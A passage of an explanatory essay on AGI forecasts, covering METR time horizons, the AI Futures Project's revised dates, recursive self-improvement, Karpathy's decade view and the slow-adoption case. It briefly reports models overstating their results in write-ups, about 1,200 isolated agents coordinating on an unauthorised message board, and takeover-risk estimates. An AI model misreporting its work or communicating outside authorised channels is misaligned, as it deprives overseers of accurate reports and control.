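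- A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The forecaster enters estimates of how fast computing and research staff will grow, how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and how quickly AI will improve at "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. As AI does more of the coding, researchers can try more ideas, so software improves faster. Better software raises effective compute, which produces AI that codes even better. Once AI does all the coding, further gains come from improvements in its research taste, until people are no longer needed.

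The group first used METR's time horizons to estimate the compute that an automated coder needs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows what horizon such a system would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on "coding uplift", the number of times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. They prefer the second, and its simplest version assumes that the gain from AI doubles at a steady rate:

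u = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(m/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift, m is the number of months from now and d is the doubling time of the gain. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

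The present uplift is uncertain. Anthropic staff surveyed in April reported an average uplift of 4, but such reports may be too high. An experiment by METR found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the gain keeps doubling every five months, starting from 4 would bring the date forward to September 2027, and starting from 1.2 would put it back to May 2029. These dates are less than two years apart, despite the large difference in uplift, because the gain grows exponentially.

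### How the group's dates have moved

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Median somewhat after 2027 | Median somewhat after 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

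In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In December 2025 the medians moved later, mainly because in the new model AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding.

Some press reports took this to mean that the forecasters had abandoned short timelines. But when they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year and their medians were somewhat later, as *AI 2027* explains in a note added in November 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). A median can be later than the most likely year because a forecast can have a long tail of late dates. In August 2026, for example, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% only by October 2070. In December 2025, Kokotajlo did move his median to a later date, but it was still only four years away.

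By April 2026 the dates had moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of METR's new tasks and the strong results of new models. He also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needed, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stays constant, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

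The August change was smaller and came with the new methods, which gave dates similar to the old method's. The group had also been comparing the scenario with actual events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75%.

METR's assessment of Anthropic caused the November change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reached five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of this by November below 4%. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating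 AI before 2028.

They reached the 2027 date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speedup per point on the index | July or December 2027 |
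| Run the full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The earliest date, February 2027, also rests on a doubtful assumption. In the typical run that gives this date, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. But when models had to design new evaluations of AI in METR's November tests, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

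The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that a small change in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date.

### Recursive self-improvement

According to the modern version of I. J. Good's argument for an explosion of progress, if AI makes researchers faster, they produce better AI sooner, which makes them faster again. This doesn't require a machine that can design a better one by itself.

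Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large the effect on researchers must already be if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Progress comes from both software and training compute, and AI has mainly sped up the software. If software supplied half of the earlier growth, software progress must be three times as fast to double the total. If it supplied two-thirds, software progress must be two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times as fast.

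Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

pace of software progress ∝ √(labour × computing)

With the same chips, making software progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times with the company's internal models. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

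Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, takes that possibility seriously. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He meant AI much better than people at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

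Under Cotra's formula, a shortage of computing could also slow the process. If the supply of chips for experiments stayed the same, doubling the pace of software progress again would take four times as much labour, and a tenfold increase would take a hundred times as much. AI can supply much of that labour, but new ideas also get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or levels off depends on which effect is stronger, much as Kurzweil's equations depend on whether the exponent a is above or below 1. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year, but there is little evidence about longer periods.

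In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI could supply the ideas. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

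These results are compatible with METR's, because AI can speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments while people decide what to try. That speedup may level off when people can't come up with good ideas fast enough. Epoch's test covered only one problem, and better models have come out since, but it is still direct evidence against assuming that AI can already run the research by itself.

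### Work that is hard to score

METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Reinforcement learning works best on the same kind of task, because a program can score each attempt immediately. But researchers may not know for months whether they chose a good research direction.

METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did and failed to design useful evaluations. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised that AI fell short on open-ended work.

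A model's time horizon depends heavily on how easily its results can be checked. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources as on METR's tasks, and a half to a third as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A model with a one-week horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about five months on the easily checked tasks and about two days on the company tasks.

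Ramez Naam finds a much larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares the 80% horizons that forecasters infer from Epoch index scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. The inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Redwood instead compares tasks directly, which may explain part of the difference between its figures and Naam's.

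A gap of 33 to 41 times is just over five doublings, or about a year and a half at the latest pace. If real work lagged by a constant year and a half, AI would manage year-long tasks around the beginning of 2030 instead of mid-2028. Naam's more serious objection is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but if AI keeps improving more slowly at real work than on tests, dates based on test scores will be too early by a growing margin.

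### How this compares with Kurzweil's method

Kurzweil extrapolated the trend in the price of computing and then had to judge when the software would be ready. Time horizons measure what the hardware and software can do together, so a forecast based on them needs neither that judgment nor an estimate of how fast the brain computes. It still needs a threshold, and Kokotajlo's choice between a one-year and a three-year horizon serves the same purpose as Kurzweil's choice between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

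A mistake about the threshold shifts a forecast date less when progress is faster. A thousandfold error would move Kurzweil's dates by ten years, but with one doubling every 3.6 months it would move a date by only three years.

That advantage lasts only as long as the trend does, and Kurzweil has a much longer record to extend. His curve covers a century and five kinds of machine, and computing kept getting cheaper through several changes of technology. METR's curve covers seven years and only language models, so we don't know whether its trend would continue through a similar change.

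## The case for about a decade

Forecasters who expect AGI in about ten years mostly accept that AI is improving fast at tasks a program can score. But they think an AI worker also needs abilities that those tasks don't measure, that making it dependable will take years, and that growth in computing will slow before AGI is built. Andrej Karpathy made the best-known version of this case in October 2025. Two months later he changed his mind about coding agents. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him and shared many of his doubts, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

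### The missing abilities

Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. When others in the industry called 2025 the year of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, he said agents would take a decade. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel to think of an agent as an employee or intern and ask why nobody would yet give it the job. He said agents weren't intelligent enough, handled images and sound too poorly, couldn't operate a computer properly and couldn't remember what people told them. He thought fixing all of this would take about ten years.

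Continual learning is the ability to keep learning on the job. Training sets the strengths of a model's internal connections, which then stay fixed. Karpathy compared what a model retains from training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text of the current conversation to working memory. A model can use what a colleague tells it today, but it loses that information when the conversation ends unless someone supplies it again, so it doesn't improve over six months as an intern would. People turn the day's experience into lasting knowledge, partly in their sleep, and Karpathy saw nothing similar in models.

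Patel asked why this should take ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy said he was relying on intuition from about fifteen years of watching AI predictions succeed or fail. He said the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and that on average "it just feels like a decade to me".

He had also seen people try to build agents too early. At OpenAI he worked on one that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It mostly stumbled around, so it hardly ever earned a reward and had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which give them a basic understanding of what is on the screen. This history is good reason to think some abilities have to come before others, but it doesn't show how long the next one will take.

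Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, objected that Karpathy expected about as much progress in the next ten years as in the last ten, even though investment had grown hugely and AI was already helping researchers. METR's later study of Anthropic supports the objection. If Karpathy meant ten years of work at the old pace, that work would take a little over five years at METR's main estimate of 1.9 times that pace, and about seven at its lower estimate of 1.4 times. His decade would then end in early 2031 or late 2032. But METR measured progress on tests that are easy to score, and progress on memory may be slower.

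By late 2026, parts of Karpathy's list looked out of date. For example, he had said that AI systems had no culture because they didn't write things down for one another. A crude form of what he said was missing appeared in July 2026, when about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated on a message board that nobody had authorised, as METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

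Learning on the job is still a problem. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He says GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He wrote this in November, after moving his forecast much earlier, so he had no reason to exaggerate the weakness.

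### The march of nines

Karpathy's second argument comes from his time at Tesla. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first "nine" of reliability. The second nine is 99%, the third is 99.9%, and he said each takes about the same amount of work. His team got through two or three nines in five years. If each nine takes two years, a product that needs five (99.999%) will take ten years, and an impressive demonstration will be ready after the first two.

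Small differences in reliability matter a great deal in long tasks. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole task, the chance of finishing is

P = pⁿ

| Success per step | 20-step task | 200-step task | Length at which the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Practically zero | 7 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 13% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 693 steps |

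An agent that gets 90% of steps right will fail a 20-step task about 88% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time, which makes it useful. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 98% of the time, which makes it fairly dependable. If the task has 200 steps, the agent needs 99.9% accuracy per step to succeed even 82% of the time.

In the last column, the length of task that an agent can finish half the time grows tenfold with each extra nine of reliability. METR calls this length the time horizon, and at the latest pace it grows about tenfold a year. If real tasks were chains of equal steps, AI would be gaining about one nine a year in software, compared with one every 20 to 30 months at Tesla. Karpathy may be right that each nine takes equal work, but AI companies are putting in more work every year.

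In real tasks, though, an agent can notice a mistake and go back. If it fixes nine out of ten of its errors, its reliability rises from 99% to 99.9% per step without any improvement in the underlying model. A driver often can't undo a mistake, but programmers have tests that catch many errors, which helps explain why AI has improved so quickly at coding.

Karpathy replied that serious software is more like driving than people think, since one error could expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Patel added that speed increases the risk. A person has a driving accident about once every seven years, by his figure. A coding agent that was just as careful but worked fifty times as fast would make a serious mistake about every seven weeks.

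### Driverless cars

In 1986 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a truck that drove itself on roads. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo gave Karpathy a ride around Palo Alto in a self-driving car. It drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought the technology was nearly ready. In October 2025 he thought it was still far from finished. Waymo had few cars, they didn't pay for themselves, and people in remote centres helped them more than passengers might expect. He said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.

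By November 2026, Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, the company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). That is an improvement of about three-quarters of a nine.

But on 11 November, California barred the cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, though it said there had been no collisions or injuries. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On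 The Same Day* (November 2026).

A closed freeway is the kind of rare situation that makes the later nines of reliability slow to reach. Karpathy would count self-driving as finished when people no longer need a driving licence, and by that standard it is still unfinished forty years after the truck. By the easier standard of a safe taxi service on city streets, it arrived roughly a decade after his perfect ride. Either way, his experience is a good argument against predicting a product's arrival from its first demonstration.

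It is less clear that office work will follow the same path. Patel pointed out that engineers spent much of those years getting cars to recognise what they saw and respond sensibly to the unexpected, such as a person waving traffic down another road. Today's models already have much of that ability, so putting them into a new occupation might be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that ability really comes without extra work. But he agreed that software is far easier to change than anything in the physical world, "a million times easier", and that running another copy of a model costs much less than building another car. These differences make Waymo's history weaker evidence of a long wait for AI remote workers, the case that matters most for AGI, than of a long wait for robots.

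### Moravec's paradox and the problem of agency

In the 1980s Hans Moravec and other roboticists noticed what is now called Moravec's paradox: it was easier to make a computer play draughts well than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. The usual explanation is that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years improving perception and movement, so people do them without effort and don't notice how much computing they take. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it hard partly because their brains are not adapted to it.

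Ege Erdil uses a similar idea to argue that progress in reasoning is weak evidence about the rest of human work. In 2025, Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Erdil expected that in about 2045 AI would become able to do everything a remote worker does. Besiroglu expected this about five years earlier.

Erdil pointed out that many of AI's milestones since 1950, including chess and Go, had involved complex reasoning in narrow settings, so it shouldn't have been a great surprise that language models learned to reason as well. They still lacked agency, the ability to pursue a goal through a long series of actions in an unfamiliar setting. His example was an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude played the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had been trained on a lot of text about the game and could probably have told a player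 how to get through a cave called Mount Moon, but when it played, it got stuck there for 48 hours.

Patel replied that agency might be easy too, since developers had turned language models into chatbots, and then into reasoning models, with only about 1% more computing. Besiroglu thought this was misleading. Reasoning looked easy to add in 2025 because developers could start from models trained on trillions of words, but anyone attempting it in 2015 would have had to build such models first. Agency might also look easy in hindsight but still take years of preparation.

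Erdil also thought that people underestimate how much a job involves. He expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but even travel agents spend most of the day on other things. People who count the tasks AI can do may therefore think a job is nearly automated when most of it remains.

In 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem before robots could fold laundry as fast as people, which fits the paradox well. But Erdil's expectations have changed. In 2025 he said AI seemed very far from being able to play an arbitrary new game from Steam, an online games store, and Besiroglu said it would substantially change his mind if AI finished one. In November 2026, Erdil told Patel that he expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam during 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

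Besiroglu said that revenue of about $500 billion at OpenAI would also change his mind a lot, but that $100 billion would not. OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). The company is still far from the $500 billion mark, though AI may be about to pass Besiroglu's other test, which is about ability.

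### Limits on scaling

Besiroglu roughly estimated how quickly AI was gaining the abilities it lacked. Over about ten years, the computing used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude. In that time AI had gained roughly three major abilities: playing complex games, using language and reasoning. That is about one every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in computing. He suggested that AI might still need the ability to stay coherent over long periods, to act with agency, and to understand images and sound as people do.

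If these are three separate abilities and each takes three years, AI would have them all by about 2034. If each instead takes a thousandfold increase in computing, they need nine more factors of ten, and Besiroglu thought only three or four were available before AI would take up a sizable share of the world's output. At the present growth of fivefold a year, counting from 2025, those three or four would run out between 2029 and 2031, which is enough for one more ability, perhaps a little more. Counting years and counting computing therefore give dates decades apart, and three past cases provide little basis for choosing between them.

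Other writers also expect the growth to slow around 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that investment in computing and research can't keep growing at current rates much beyond then. Patel said in *Dwarkesh Patel*, an episode of the podcast Limitless, that fourfold annual growth would use up the available energy by 2028, or 2030 at the latest.

By Epoch's figures, purchases of AI chips rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025, to $196 billion a year. At that rate they would reach about $11 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of world output. Buyers might conceivably spend that much if AI had already transformed the economy, but they couldn't keep increasing their spending at the same rate.

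A slowdown would lower the chance of AGI arriving in any given year. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how much more effective compute AGI needs, and spreads the probability evenly over the next twenty tenfold increases. Each increase then has a 5% chance of being the one that produces AGI. Bigger budgets, cheaper chips and a threefold yearly gain from software now multiply effective compute by about 16 each year, which is about 1.2 tenfold increases.

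| What happens from 2031 | Growth in effective compute per year | Chance of AGI arriving in each year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 16-fold | 6% |
| Budgets stop growing | 4.5-fold | 3.3% |
| Budgets stop growing and software gains fall to 1.6-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.9% |

The chance per year falls by almost half if budgets alone level off, and by more than two-thirds if software progress slows as well. Software progress might well slow, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In the middle row, the forecaster's probability reaches 50% in late 2038 instead of spring 2035.

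That result depends on how much progress is still needed. If the same forecaster had spread the probability over ten increases instead of twenty, the chance of AGI would reach 50% in early 2031 with or without the slowdown. Limits on scaling can delay AGI only if they apply before it arrives, so they give little support to the decade view unless the other arguments are right.

They also make the mid-2030s an odd time to expect AGI. In the table, AGI is more likely to arrive in any given year before 2031 than in any year after it. *The case for AGI by 2030* concludes that developers will probably either reach AGI by about 2030 or see progress slow significantly, though it allows for something in between. Someone who accepts this reasoning can still have a median in the mid-2030s, but only by averaging an early arrival with a much later one.

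### How opinion moved in 2025 and 2026

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* how expected dates moved closer in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. Later in 2025 they moved further away again. Metaculus's date for general AI slipped too.

By the time Wiblin published his explanation, opinion was already reversing. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) reviews seven pieces of evidence from the first half of the year and finds them less decisive than they first appear. AI still struggled with complex work in the real world. Researchers had tested this by having AI run simulated vending machines, organise live events, and manage a real café and shop, with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin counts the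 gap between tidy and messy tasks among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

One of his examples shows why he was cautious. Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400%, which would have taken it past world output in 2028. In the third quarter it grew by 47%, still about 370% a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong within months.

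### Karpathy changes his mind about coding

In the October interview, Karpathy said that coding agents had helped him little when he wrote nanochat, a small working copy of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code. They kept trying to replace his unusual design with the standard one. He thought the industry was pretending that the agents' code was amazing when it was "slop".

Karpathy went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December, according to a post described in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). He called it the biggest change to his way of working in about twenty years of programming, and thought that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month. In March he told a podcast that he had hardly typed a line of code since December. *OpenAI cofounder says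 he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reports that he was nervous about falling behind.

He hasn't withdrawn all of his criticisms. In the post about his new habits, he said agents made the sort of mistakes a hasty junior developer makes. They acted on wrong assumptions without checking them, didn't ask for clarification, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He advised anyone whose code mattered to "watch them like a hawk".

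In spring 2026 Karpathy spoke at a conference held by the investment firm Sequoia. *Sequoia Ascent 2026* (2026), a summary he had an AI model write, again gives December 2025 as the turning point. He also said that AI was strongest where its work could be checked. According to *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0, Jagged Intelligence* (Podcast Alpha, 2026), his example was Claude Opus 4.7, which could reorganise a 100,000-line program but would advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, leaving the car behind.

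In May he joined Anthropic, where he is helping to start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training new models, as Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports. He said the next few years would be "especially formative". He doesn't appear to have given a new date for AGI and may still expect it in about 2035. But one of the weaknesses he based that estimate on improved in two months, and he is now working on the kind of acceleration that the estimate left out.

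### Patel moves from ten years to four

Patel's doubts were mainly about continual learning, which he described as a huge bottleneck in his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. In an interview with Limitless, he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%.

That December, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that the laboratories' own methods were evidence that they were not close to building an AI that could learn on the job as people do. They were using reinforcement learning to train models in one skill after another, which would be a waste of effort if they would soon have an AI that could pick up those skills by itself. He was "moderately bearish" about the short term but expected enormous changes in the long term.

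In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now thinks that models can become excellent AI researchers without being able to learn on the job, and that they will then work out how to add that ability. He expects a year of automated research to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

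Much of his confidence comes from mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium problem in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that AI was good at proofs but had shown very little ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel thinks this matters less for AI research, because AI companies mainly want methods that work rather than the understanding mathematicians seek, and persistent trial and error can find many such methods.

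Patel supports this with a study he paid for, in which a Princeton student compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mostly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text, and he sees no reason why AI couldn't do that kind of work.

Patel answers a critic, Cindy Wu, who objected that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into a number that AI can't cheat. He replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters a new video game. But having a measure doesn't guarantee that AI will find the idea that improves it. In Epoch's October experiment the goal was perfectly measurable, and the two models that hadn't seen the human method still fell far short of it. Patel's new date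 depends on AI soon getting much better at finding such ideas, and if it doesn't, his old objection still stands.

### Who still expects a decade

Erdil's forecast has changed less. In 2025 he gave 2045 for the automation of all remote work, and in November 2026 he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Full automation is harder if it includes physical jobs, so his forecast may have moved by more than five years.

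| Forecaster | Earlier view | Latest view |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | AGI in about 2035 (October 2025) | No new date |
| Patel | Superintelligence at least most of a decade away (early 2026) | Superintelligence by 2030 (November 2026) |
| Erdil | All remote work in about 2045 (2025) | Full automation by 2040, median (November 2026) |
| Besiroglu | All remote work in about 2040 (2025) | No new date |
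| Redwood Research | About 15% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | Just under 30% (2026) |

Someone can change their mind a great deal without adopting the short view. In Redwood Research's forecast, the author nearly doubled the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, but still thinks it more likely than not that this won't happen by then.

Mowshowitz has little sympathy for forecasters who changed their forecasts in November. He thinks many of them were making up for not having paid attention earlier, and asks whether they needed METR's staff to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He has a point about the timing, but forecasters had good reason to want an outside check on companies with products to sell.

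Of the people in the table, only Erdil has clearly restated the decade view in late 2026, and he applies it to full automation. Karpathy's date for AGI also fits this view, if he still stands by that date. Erdil disagrees with people who expect superintelligence sooner mainly about whether AI could improve itself very rapidly through better software alone, with roughly the same chips and data. He puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10% to 20%, far lower than Kokotajlo does.

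## Use in the economy, and the case for later

People who agree about what AI can do may still disagree by decades about when it will transform the economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-developed case for a late date. They argue that people and organisations take decades to make full use of a powerful technology. So far AI has had little measurable effect on economic output, which fits their view, but the data can't show how quickly people would adopt a much more capable AI.

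### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people will adopt AI gradually and stay in control of it. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, and they offer this as their median outcome without giving probabilities.

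The essay distinguishes stages that move at different speeds. The table compares them with the history of electricity and gives AI examples from slides Narayanan prepared for the World Bank.

| Stage | Electricity | AI in software |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The principles of electromagnetism | Language models |
| Application | Motors and lamps | AI code editors |
| Adoption | Factory owners replace the steam engine with an electric motor | Individuals make simple apps with AI |
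| Adjustment | Owners redesign factories around many small motors | Software tailored to each user |

Before electricity, a factory's machines ran off belts connected to one large engine. An owner who swapped that engine for an electric motor gained little. The big gains came from giving machines their own motors and rearranging the building to suit the work. Power stations were selling electricity by the early 1880s, but factory electrification didn't gather pace in the United States until after 1914–17, as Rinehart (2026) told the Senate, citing the economic historian Paul David.

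In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) listed what slows the later stages for AI. Companies have to connect models to their existing systems. Much of what doctors and lawyers know isn't written down where a model could learn it, and some regulations forbid useful applications outright. But the obstacle people cite most is reliability.

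His team measured reliability separately from accuracy. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can hand those tasks to it. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, so someone has to check all its work. Among models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A similar pattern would follow from Karpathy's argument about the nines.

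Narayanan also argues that AI speeds up only part of a job. By his rough estimate, coding and debugging made up a third of software engineering before AI. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding is a third of an engineer's work (f = 1/3) and AI makes it ten times as fast (s = 10), the engineer gets 1.43 times as much done. Even if coding took no time at all, that figure would rise only to 1.5, because engineers would still have to decide what to build, test it and take responsibility for it. This is a good explanation of why faster coding hasn't eliminated most jobs at software companies, but it is weaker as a forecast because f can change. An AI that could also plan and test would raise f, and at f = 0.9 the same tenfold speed would make the whole job more than five times as fast.

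### What they concede, and what they don't

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios and called superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. Narayanan was more conditional in his keynote, where he said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, which he thinks a laboratory could achieve. He also agreed with people who say AGI is already here, if they mean that today's models are capable enough to transform the economy. In his view, that transformation requires no further milestone, only a couple of decades of gradual adoption. That puts it in about 2046, at the early end of the long view.

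He denies that self-improvement would automatically lead to the rest. AI that improves AI would make the most progress where a program can check the result, as it can for speed and efficiency, but creativity is very hard to check. Other limits lie outside the laboratory. A new drug, for example, needs clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years no matter how quickly someone designs the molecule.

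Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan gave the latest version of the case for later dates on 10 November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to test regularly whether it can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning that AI is improving itself. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. They still hold that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on how fast AI improves.

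They now treat such limits as problems to work on. For drug trials, they ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. If that effort succeeds, the date they forecast will move earlier.

### Quiggin's argument about demand

John Quiggin's reason for doubting a rapid transformation comes from the 2005 review of Kurzweil's book and is unrelated to slow institutions. Quiggin reposted the review this October after noticing that it already contained the analysis he wanted for a current debate about AI and growth.

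In *Singularity draft review*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, John Q (2005) accepted that computers might become a thousand times as powerful in twenty years and asked what people would do with them. People might do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, in which case computing would add less and less to growth. Or digital technology might take over more and more of the economy, as it had with photography and music. By his figures, the yearly rate of technical progress in communications jumped from 4 or 5% to 70% around 1990.

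Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity ε stays constant, the quantity Q that people buy at price P is proportional to P^(−ε), so

spending = P × Q ∝ P^(1−ε)

People spend more on computing as it gets cheaper if the price elasticity of demand is above 1, and less if it is below 1. Suppose computing starts at 5% of all spending, its price falls a thousandfold in twenty years, and spending on everything else stays the same. The amount of computing a dollar buys then grows 41% a year, and multiplying that rate by computing's share of spending gives a rough figure for what it adds to economic growth.

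| Elasticity | Spending on computing after 20 years | Share of all spending | Added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A quarter as much | 1.3% | 0.5 points |
| 1 | The same | 5% | 2 points |
| 1.2 | 4 times as much | 17% | 7 points |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 62% | 26 points |

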